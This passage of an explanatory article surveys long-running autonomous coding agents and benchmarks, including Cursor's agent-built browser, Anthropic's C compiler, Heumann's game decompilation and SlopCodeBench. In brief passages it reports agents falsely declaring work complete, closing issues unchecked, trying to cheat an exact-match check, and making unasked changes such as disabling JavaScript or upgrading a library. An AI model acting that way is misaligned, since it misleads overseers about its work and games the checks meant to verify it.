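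Another way to test whether agents rely on remembered code is to make them write in a different language from the original's, so they can't copy it word for word. MirrorCode does this with Ada. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues did it on ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The drop for the Claude models could mean that they had been drawing on memory, or just that the rule kept them from using the most suitable language.

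Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids this problem by using ten tasks from company codebases that aren't on the public internet, such as billing, tax calculations and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 came first and resolved 38.8%, so agents can do some work on code they have never seen. But these tasks are changes to existing systems, with no reference program to copy, so the lower score can't be attributed to the lack of remembered code. Rebuilding an unpublished command-line program under MirrorCode's rules would be a much better test.

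### Projects with no program to copy

Some ordinary projects have a reference program. A company may want to move an old tool to a new language, replace a library that is no longer supported, or make a slow program faster without changing its results. Agents that built compilers and browsers similarly had published standards and existing software to work from. MirrorCode is a fairly direct guide to what an agent could do with the shop's stock report.

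MirrorCode is a weaker guide for the shop's checkout, even if the shop wants an exact copy. Its programs take text and print text, so a script can quickly compare a copy's output with the original's. A checkout has buttons, a payment provider and customers who press "back" at the wrong moment. When Yang, Bao and colleagues turned open-source projects into similar tasks, they had to leave out projects that needed a screen or input devices, along with many that wouldn't build on Linux.

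A reference program also records what the software does, which may not be what its owner wants. If the old stock report counts returned items twice, an exact copy will too, and it will pass every test. Someone has to know about the mistake and tell the agent not to copy it.

The biggest loss without a reference program is an automatic source of correct outputs. Yang, Bao and colleagues used agents to produce 665,512 tests for 1,648 programs, an average of 404 each. They could automate this because the original program gave the right output for any input. For new software, a person has to decide what each output should be. The gotree program has 2,001 tests. If the shop wanted that many examples for its new returns system and each took five minutes to work out, the work would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Epoch AI's estimate for writing all of gotree by hand starts at two weeks,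 so specifying a program that thoroughly can take as long as writing it.

In practice, people write a page or two and leave the agent to infer the rest, which agents do much less reliably than building from a full specification. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has agents make changes to open-source projects and grades them on criteria that the projects' maintainers wrote, covering design as well as correctness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A solution earns partial credit for the criteria it meets but nothing if it fails an essential one, so these scores aren't shares of tasks completed. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unwritten constraints. An agent rebuilding gotree needs these skills much less, because it can run the original to see how the program behaves.

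Together, the two benchmarks suggest that a large job with precise answers can be easier to leave to an agent than a smaller one with vague instructions. However, the reference program may not be the reason scores are higher on MirrorCode. FrontierCode's graders also judge the quality of the code, and some of the MirrorCode solutions might score badly by that standard.

The target programs in MirrorCode and ProgramBench, such as gotree, also don't change during a run. The shop's owner, however, may decide halfway through that customers can take store credit instead of a refund, and the agent then has to rework database records and emails it had already finished. Neither benchmark requires an agent to change a finished design, so a high score is no evidence that the code could accommodate a new decision.

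A team without a reference program may still be able to assemble part of one. For example, the shop's staff may have been handling returns by hand, with last year's 600 cases and each customer's refund recorded in a spreadsheet. A developer could give the agent 400 of these cases as examples and hold out the other 200 to check its work. Some of the software's refunds will differ from the recorded ones, and a person will have to decide in each case whether the software or the staff member got it wrong.

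## Arranging a run that lasts days or weeks

Suppose the online shop has a specification for its returns system and 200 held-out test cases, and a developer starts the agent on Friday evening. By Monday the agent may have forgotten a refund rule, drifted into redesigning the order page, or stopped on Saturday morning because it wrongly judged the work complete. If several agents share the work, they can delay one another. Designers of long runs have added a safeguard to the harness for each of these problems, and in 2026 they tried these safeguards on projects as large as a browser and a compiler.

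### Keeping one agent going

The usual protection against lost context is to keep important information in files outside the conversation. For the 25-hour run that built a design tool, Choi used four such files. One contained the specification, including what the agent should leave out. Another divided the work into milestones, with commands for checking each one. The third contained instructions for the agent to keep each change small and to repair a failed check before starting anything new. The agent used the last to record its progress and the reasons for its decisions. If the shop's agent writes the half-cent rounding rule there, it can still look up the rule after compaction.

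Agents can drift from the goal even when they still have all the information. In the three-month project described in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026), agents reconstructing the source code of a commercial video game sometimes moved on before finishing a function, or closed an issue without checking the work properly. Heumann wrote down the goal and the working rules, and a timer prompted the agents to reread them every hour. Heumann also had the agents compact their context when it was 42% full instead of the default 90%, because the details of finished functions were just clutter. Heumann thought the hourly reminder worked very well but did not measure its effect. Changing how agents manage context can also do harm. In the Qwen Code releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested, such changes were among those most often associated with worse results.

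The remedy for early stopping is cruder. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a harness that is little more than a few lines of script, which start a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ends. An agent that wrongly thinks the project is finished ends only its own session. The next one starts with an empty context window, so it doesn't inherit the previous session's confusion, but it has to work out where the project stands. Carlini therefore told the agents to keep detailed progress notes. The loop has no way of recognising that the project really is finished, so a person has to stop it. (One agent did stop it by accident, with a command that killed the script.)

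Running tests on every commit, or saved set of changes, protects against regressions. Late in Carlini's project, agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up tests that rejected any commit that broke existing code. With one agent, this adds only the time the tests take to run, but with hundreds it can stop the whole project, as Cursor discovered.

### Cursor's browser

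In late 2025, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, began building a web browser with agents. A browser is an enormous project, but public standards specify most of what it should do. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that he asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then repeatedly told it to "keep going". The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the overall project, got stuck on complicated details, and often stopped and declared success when it was far from finished.

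Lin then tried several agents with equal status. Each agent used a shared file to check what the others were doing and claim a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't write to it at once. But agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would have without waiting for the lock.

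Lin next let agents read the file freely, and the harness rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that no agent took responsibility for the hard parts. The agents chose small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

In the next version, a planner decided what to do, an executor led the work and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to start another. This solved most of the coordination problems, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and nobody could change the plan before then. Lin therefore merged the planner and the executor into one agent that worked continuously, and dropped the judge. That agent now had to plan, hand out tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was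 done. It slept at random, stopped other agents, did the work itself and declared the project complete too early.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, then reports to the planner that assigned the task, including any concerns and departures from the plan. Workers get no information about one another, so they don't compete over a shared file. Lin also removed an agent that had checked and merged all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

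With this system, the agents ran for close to a week in January 2026 and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin said in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) that about 2,000 agents were working at the peak. Once a run had started, a person could stop it but could not steer the agents.

Lin let the agents make mistakes that would have blocked a normal project. At first, Lin required every commit to be correct, but then a single typo could stop everyone. Many agents would try to fix the same error and interfere with each other's changes. After Lin dropped the rule, small errors appeared, but other agents fixed them a few commits later. Lin describes the error rate as small and constant but gives no figure. The follow-up post suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair it for release.

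The agents ran unattended for the week, but people rewrote the instructions between runs when they saw where the agents had gone wrong. An early instruction to implement the web standards led agents to work extensively on features that hardly anyone uses. The first simple version also had an architecture that couldn't be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the specification. In a later run with better instructions, agents split the code into self-contained modules. This badly broke the code at first, but they had it working again within a few days.

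### What outsiders found in the browser

Cursor made the code public in January. On the 16th, two days after Cursor's first post, a developer reported trying to build the browser and failing with 34 errors (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). The project's automatic checks were failing, and none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, so none could be turned into a program that runs. The developer concluded that the browser had apparently never worked.

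That overstates the evidence. At their peak, the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour, or 100 every six minutes, and Lin's design allowed any commit to fail. But Cursor had published the code without build instructions or a version known to work. A small, constant error rate may be acceptable when agents will fix the errors within minutes, but it is a problem for someone who downloads the code at an arbitrary moment.

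Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied on Hacker News that the harness could leave the code incomplete for a while but that it "does converge". Lin also merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. Willison followed the new instructions and got a working browser window. When Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but a little slow. One of the agents had disabled JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because others were still building support for it.

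Cursor had also said that the agents built the browser from scratch, and critics objected that they had used a lot of existing code. The browser included parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine, for reading HTML and matching styles to page elements, and a library for two kinds of page layout. Lin replied that the agents had written most of the engine themselves but conceded that they could have written some of the borrowed parts too. The instructions hadn't said which libraries they could use. One agent had added a finished JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing one.

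Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer who posts as polyglotfacto, read the code that decides when to redraw a page, which is an important component but only one of many. The comments in the code use the HTML standard to explain the design, but Terzian says they get the standard wrong and that the architecture makes no sense. Terzian thinks experts should design such a system and periodically review each part.

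Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) reports that the firm's software rated the whole codebase 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase, its target for new systems. The firm sells this kind of analysis, and it didn't test whether the browser displays pages correctly. Lin reports that new agents could still understand the code and make progress, so the low rating may matter less to agents than to people.

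*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes, the developer who had failed to build Cursor's browser, then made another one by steering a single Codex agent for three days. The new browser has 20,000 lines of code, against about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and uses no third-party Rust libraries. It displays HTML and CSS, and Willison could install and run it straight away. The two browsers don't have the same features, and Cursor was studying its harness rather than making a product. Still, the number of lines is a poor measure of how much of a browser an unattended run has produced.

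### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published the compiler project in February 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C, without internet access. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor. It can also build SQLite, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

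There was no planner. Each agent usually picked the next obvious problem and claimed it by creating a small file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system Git rejected the second claim. Cursor's locks had failed with a similar number of agents. One likely reason for the difference is that Cursor's agents all waited for the same file, whereas Carlini's could choose another task. The test suites also supplied hundreds of separate tasks, one for each failing test.

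This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is one big task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it didn't, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. By halving the number of suspect files each time, it could find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

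Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test suites, wrote scripts that built existing programs with the new compiler, and watched for mistakes that called for a new test. The tests also had to suit agents. Long output would have filled their context windows, so the harness printed a few lines and put the details in a log. Agents have no sense of time and would have spent hours running tests, so the harness let them run a 1% or 10% sample instead. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice regressions, but the samples differed between agents. With sixteen independent 10% samples, the chance that at least one agent would run a given test is 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

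The $20,000 covers only the use of the model. Carlini doesn't say how many hours the tests took, so the project's total cost is unknown.

Progress stalled near the end. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking working features. The agents' compiler uses GCC for part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because that part has to fit into 32 kilobytes and the compiler's own version took more than 60. The assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program, were still unreliable. The compiled programs were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations off.

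Carlini considered the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that design and long-term care of the code matter more once AI writes it.

Carlini had given earlier models the same job. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large program. The next version, Opus 4.6, produced one that could compile Linux. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, which could probably get further than this project did before it stalled.

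### Giving the testing to another agent

An agent that wrote the shop's refund code may rely on what the code is supposed to do, and report that it works without testing every case. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work among a planner, a developer and a tester, and repeats the cycle many times. All three are the same model in the same harness, with different instructions and permissions.

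Each loop starts with the software as it stands, *A*, and the evidence from the last round of testing, *E*:

(*A*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁) → (*A*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

The planner compares the evidence with the specification and chooses one small addition, along with any repairs. The addition is required so that the project doesn't turn into endless fixing. Only the developer can change the software. The tester then gets a frozen copy, runs it and reads the code. A feature counts as working only if the tester's records show that it works. The tester may still share the developer's misunderstandings, since they are the same model.

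Yan and colleagues compared three loops with a single ordinary run, using three combinations of harness and model:

| | GameCraft-Bench (score out of 100) | FrontierSWE (win rate) | ProgramBench (tests passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 44% → 71% | 60.4% → 66.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 25% → 44% | 45.3% → 57.6% |
| Pi with MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 35% → 64% | 35.8% → 52.7% |

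In GameCraft-Bench, agents build playable games from a description. FrontierSWE's tasks include writing software from scratch and making existing programs faster. The average relative improvement across the nine comparisons is 52%. That average combines different kinds of scores, because the FrontierSWE scores measure how often a setup beat the others in the study, not how good its software was.

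Some of the improvement comes from working longer. When Yan and colleagues told ordinary Codex to continue for a second and third pass, its GameCraft-Bench score rose from 49.6 to 58.2, about 40% of the gain from three loops. The other 60% seems to come from the structure. Two loops scored 64.8 and used fewer tokens than the three ordinary passes.

Removing parts of the loop also lowered the score. It fell by 8.1 points when the planner had to keep its first plan, by 6.3 when the planner worked without the test evidence, and by 7.9 when the developer started from scratch each time. On ProgramBench, the strongest model gained the least. ProgramGym's harness had also helped a weak model much more than a strong one.

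For a longer test, Yan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol an empty folder and a description of a first-person shooter with a five-minute mission, 18 enemies and a bomb to defuse. The agents worked for several days, and people intervened only to restore the network or the connection to the model when it failed. After 70 loops, the agents had recorded 81 issues and closed 65 of them. They had to reopen 17 because a later change broke something the tester had already approved. Regressions remained common even with a test in every loop, but the tester noticed these and the planner could schedule repairs. Yan and colleagues describe the game as complete and polished, though that is their opinion of their own system.

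*TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, with one manager each for planning, execution and verification. It also limits how many work cycles the team can spend fixing a failed check. If the verifier rejects a milestone that started with eight cycles, the team gets four more to fix it, then two, then one, after which the planner has to reconsider. People can file issues at any time, and the managers read them between phases. The shop's owner could use this to ask for store credit halfway through a run without interrupting the work in progress.

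### A game that looked finished

Heumann's project shows what can go wrong when the evaluator has nothing exact to compare the work with. Three agents decompiled the game (reconstructed readable source code from the finished program), and a fourth reviewed their changes. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009).

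After a month, the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable. But much of the code was wrong, though someone checking only the outcome would have seen steady progress. The agents had invented some logic and left out other parts that they thought unnecessary. The original read its settings straight from memory, but the agents had added a lookup that was orders of magnitude slower.

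The reviewer had missed these errors partly because nobody had defined what counted as correct. Heumann also wanted to modernise the game, so a difference from the original could be an improvement. The workers' code comments made this worse, because the reviewer tended to accept their explanations for changes without comparing the code with the original.

Heumann postponed the modernisation and added an automatic check that compared each reconstructed function with the original, byte for byte. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents tried to cheat the check at first. By October, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched exactly. The other 16% may still be correct, because code that behaves identically can compile to different bytes, but the check can't confirm this. Heumann says the game is fully playable. The project used an estimated 600 to 700 billion tokens, which cost about €1,200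 through subscriptions and would have cost at least $200,000 without them.

### How much people steered

Only some of these projects were unattended runs in the strict sense.

| Project | Length | What people did during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Choi's design tool | 25 hours | No interruptions |
| Cursor's browser | about a week | Nothing during the run; rewrote the instructions between runs |
| Yan and colleagues' shooter | several days, 70 loops | Restored network and model access |
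| Carlini's compiler | two weeks | Watched for mistakes; added tests and tools |
| Heumann's decompilation | three months | Revised the instructions, could message the agents, added the exact check |

The first three runs were unattended. In the compiler and decompilation projects, agents worked alone for long stretches, but people changed the conditions when something went wrong, using a comparison with GCC for the compiler and an exact check for the decompilation. Otherwise, the sixteen compiler agents might have gone on overwriting one another's fixes, and Heumann's agents would probably have finished a readable game full of invented code. MirrorCode's 19-day run was longer than any of the unattended ones here, but its tests already existed when it began.

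Agents did most of the programming in all five projects, while people worked on instructions, harnesses and checks. The quality of the result depended a lot on what the checks covered. Cursor's agents compared screenshots of their browser with reference images, and the browser did display real pages. But screenshots can't test things like the redrawing code that Terzian criticised.

Agents may take over some of this work. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes agents that diagnose faults in their own harness and patch it over successive rounds. They still need a way to tell whether the patched harness is better, which for a new program again requires deciding what correct output is. For the shop's returns system, a developer's most useful work before the weekend might be writing a script that runs the 200 held-out cases and reports only how many refunds were wrong, so that the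 agent can't copy the answers.

A script like that would test only the refunds. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the compiler's design, but new features were still breaking old ones by the end.

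## Having the agent keep extending a codebase

MirrorCode and ProgramBench score a program once, when the agent submits it, so a poor design choice doesn't lower the agent's score. In a project that keeps growing, the same choice can make a later requirement much harder to implement.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks in which this can happen. In one, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code, and the requirements arrive in five stages.

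| Stage | What the tool must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or regular expressions (patterns of characters) |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Find code by its structure, using patterns with placeholders |
| 4 | Select particular kinds of code element and fix matches automatically |
| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files too |

At the first stage, the agent can put all the Python-specific code in the search function, and every test will pass. At the second, it can add a branch for each new language or move the language-specific code out of the function. The tests will pass again if it adds branches, but by the fifth stage the function will have to handle six languages.

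The third stage can be more disruptive. With the new patterns, `print($X)` has to match any call to `print` with one argument, even if the argument contains brackets and runs over two lines. Regular expressions treat code as a sequence of characters, so to match these calls reliably, the tool has to parse each file into a tree that represents its structure. An agent that built the whole tool around regular expressions now has to replace the core or add a second search engine.

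An agent that saw all five stages at the start could plan for them, but most software projects don't start with a list of future requirements. Most of the work also comes after the first version. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost.

### How SlopCodeBench works

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 problems by hand, including a backup scheduler, a password manager and a query engine for data files. Each has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. They dropped problems that a strong agent could solve in one go or that didn't involve real design decisions.

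At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it left at the last one. It has no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design from the code. The specification covers only what a user can observe, such as commands, inputs and outputs. It doesn't name functions or suggest a structure, because that would give away part of the design. The agent sees a few examples but never the tests or their results.

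The agent also starts each new stage from its own code, never from a correct solution supplied by the benchmark. An agent that writes a poor first version of the search tool therefore starts the second stage with that version.

Orlanski and colleagues score each checkpoint in three ways. The strict score requires every test to pass, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests. The core score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly. If the search tool miscounts columns at checkpoint 2 and the agent never fixes it, the tool also fails under the strict score at checkpoints 3, 4 and 5, even if the new features work.

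The paper tested 15 models, the newest from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, passing 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196). No model passed all the checkpoints in any single problem. But GPT-5.5's isolated score was 28.1% and its core score was 66.8%, so it usually built the main feature and then failed on less obvious cases or on something from an earlier checkpoint. A user of the search tool might be happy with many of the programs that failed.

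Across models, the core score fell from 64.6% at a problem's first checkpoint to 35.5% at its last, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. These results alone don't show that the agents' earlier code caused the decline, since the later requirements may be harder.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Test results don't reflect how an agent has organised its code, so Orlanski and colleagues also calculated two quality measures at every checkpoint.

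Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each branch and loop. Each function *f* gets a "mass" that combines its complexity with its length in source lines (SLOC):

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Because of the square root, a function that is four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion is then the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

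Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC > 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose an early version of the search tool has four functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the files | 25 | 100 | 25 × 10 = 250 |
| Read the rules | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Format a match | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Sort the results | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Only the search function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 250/300, or 83%. If the agent now adds Rust support by putting five more branches and 21 more lines into that function, its mass rises to 30 × 11 = 330, and erosion rises to 330/380, or 87%. If the agent writes a separate Rust function instead, with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 250/325, or 77%.

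Verbosity is the share of lines that are needless or duplicated:

Verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ duplicated lines| / all lines

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to flag needless code, such as a loop that copies a list item by item. Verbosity is the share of lines that are flagged, duplicated or both, with each line counted once. A 1,000-line program with 250 flagged lines and 100 duplicated lines, including 50 that are both, has a verbosity of 300/1,000, or 30%.

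### How the agents' code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 at the start of a problem to 23.7 at the end.

The clearest example is a resource-management tool that Claude Opus 4.7 extended over eight checkpoints. Its main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and rose in complexity from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options. By the last, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which repeated two branches for each of seven options, one for "--name value" and one for "--name=value", when one small helper function could have handled them all.

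Verbosity grew mainly because the agents increasingly repeated code that was already there, as with the shop's second date function. Duplication rose by 96%. The density of flagged patterns hardly changed, so individual lines were about as wasteful as before.

To see whether this happens to software in general, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects and 13,667 commits from their histories.

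| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 33% in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 37% in the most popular projects.

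The difference in erosion levels is easier to interpret than the difference in speed. The agents' erosion rose five times as fast per step, but perhaps not for the same amount of new functionality, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, whereas a step in a project's history may change a few lines of a large old one. One overgrown function also moves the percentages much more in a small program. Still, many of the open-source projects had gone through years of changes and were half as eroded as the agents' programs were after at most eight checkpoints.

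Better instructions helped, up to a point. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another told the agent to write a plan before any code. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| Prompt | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just solve the task | 14.8% | 49% | 32% | $1.51 |
| Avoid these bad habits | 9.2% | 21% | 21% | $1.68 |
| Plan first | 8.2% | 29% | 25% | $1.61 |

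With either prompt, the model's code was less eroded on average than the human projects. But the prompts mostly improved the starting point, and the code then got worse at about the same rate. An exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over time when it was given the list of bad habits. Part of the large drop in GPT-5.5's strict score may be chance, since the other two models in the experiment lost at most 1.5 points with the list and at most 3.1 with the plan.

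### Results from later models

GPT-5.5's code was much less eroded than that of the four Claude models in the original study, whose erosion ranged from 70% to 76%. That difference didn't last. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, has results for several newer models on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
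| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 76% | 48% | $2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 49% | 32% | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 75% | 36% | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 56% | 16% | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 70% | 35% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 50% | 24% | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 47% | 24% | $7.91 |

At their highest effort settings, the newer Claude models have caught up with GPT-5.5 on erosion, while both GPT-6 models do worse than GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average of 19%. When Claude Opus 5.5 was set to reason for longer, it wrote much tidier code at four times the cost, but didn't pass more checkpoints.

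The best strict score has hardly moved, from 29 checkpoints to 32. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives SlopCodeBench a margin of error of 15.5 percentage points either way, so the gaps of two or three points between most of the top models mean little. The lack of progress is still odd, because scores on ProgramBench rose quickly in the same year. Agents may be stuck on the cases they have to infer, or some of the hidden tests may require behaviour that the specification doesn't settle, which would prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Orlanski and colleagues checked for such tests, but they also deliberately left edge cases unstated.

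The leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code still gets worse with each checkpoint. It also has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers have begun to train models for this kind of work, so results might change. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained partly on data built from two million pull requests in 10,175 projects. An agent works through a project's pull requests in their original order, building each on its own earlier changes.

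### Whether messy code makes later work harder

If erosion hinders the agents themselves, they should do worse at the next checkpoint when their code is more eroded. Orlanski and colleagues tested this and found almost no correlation between erosion and performance at the next checkpoint.

| Measured at one checkpoint | Correlation with passing the next | Correlation with the next one's cost |
|---|---|---|
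| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for. Erosion accounts for about 3% of the variation in the next checkpoint's cost, and the number of lines accounts for 25%. The 25% may overstate the effect of size, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which may cost more for other reasons.

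An agent can also easily lower erosion without improving the code. For example, it could cut the 100-line search function into five pieces at arbitrary points, each with a complexity of about 6. Erosion would drop from 83% to zero, but a reader would have to jump between five functions to follow a search instead of reading one. Conversely, a long function that picks one of 30 simple commands can be easy to read despite its high complexity.

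In *If coding is solved, what now?*, Sebastian (2026) argues that it often takes human intuition and taste to judge how sloppy code is. Sebastian, who works on this problem at the software company Earendil, also found that asking an AI model to judge the code rarely works.

The mess may still be harmful. Orlanski and colleagues measure cost as what an agent spends on the next checkpoint, not what a developer would spend on a change two years later, and eight checkpoints may be too few for the damage to appear. Some practitioners, including HumanLayer in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, report codebases that became unmaintainable. But so far, the evidence that agents' code gets messier is much stronger than the evidence that erosion or verbosity, as SlopCodeBench measures them, makes agents fail.

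### Chains in which every step has to succeed

SlopCodeBench's programs are small, and the agents spent an average of half an hour or less on each checkpoint. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) gives agents much bigger steps. Its benchmark has 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. The agent starts each step with the code it left at the end of the previous one.

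In one chain, the agent uses Java to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some calculations. An agent that had assumed a single number type has to find all the code that depends on this assumption. The agent gets the specification for each new version and usually some sample tests, but the grader runs different ones.

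The chains cover four kinds of work, and the agents found some much harder than others.

| Kind of work | Chains | Example | Attempts that solved the whole chain, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a library faster | 18 | The cryptography library BoringSSL | 15.0% |
| Moving to a newer framework | 13 | A web application, from Rails 4.0 to 8.1 | 13.9% |
| Adding features | 18 | A client for the Tor network, over 12 releases | 5.1% |
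| Following a standard through its versions | 20 | The Lua interpreter | 2.9% |

In the first kind, the library's output must never change, while in the last, the agent must build a system and then repeatedly change what it does. The ranking therefore fits the idea that changing requirements cause the trouble. But the agent also starts the Lua chain with an empty folder and the BoringSSL chain with a working library, so building the first version may be part of the difficulty.

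Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the nine models, solving 18.5% of chains per attempt and 31.9% at least once in four attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 was close behind with 17.8%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 6.9%. Of the 69 chains, 38 were not solved by any model.

These scores are low partly because one failed step fails the whole chain, as with the five parts of the shop's returns system. The median chain has eight steps, and an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each step would solve 43% of eight-step chains (0.9⁸).

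Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps. If the outcome of each step had been independent of the others, it would have solved only about 1% of eight-step chains (0.568⁸). It solved far more than that because its successes and failures clustered. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

The later steps may have failed for reasons other than being built on broken code. Some chains are hard from start to finish. Most graders also retest old features, so one unrepaired mistake can by itself fail every later step. Running the later steps from a correct version of the earlier ones would have separated these effects, but Zeng and colleagues left that for future work.

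Many attempts also failed a step before there was much to extend. In the first fifth of a chain, only 54.7% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts had passed every step so far. By the last fifth, 19.2% had, which is about a third of those that started well. The first step can be very large. For the PHP interpreter, its reference solution has about 37,000 lines. An agent that fails there has failed to build the program, so its score isn't evidence about how well it extends one.

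More time might not have helped. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, because agents usually stopped once the sample tests or their own tests passed. Sometimes they assumed that whatever the existing code did was correct. In one chain, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that a calculation returned "not a number" where the documentation specified 0, but accepted this because the previous release's code did the same. It stopped with more than three hours left.

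Agents that passed had often compared their work with something independent. During a migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

### Why later steps fail

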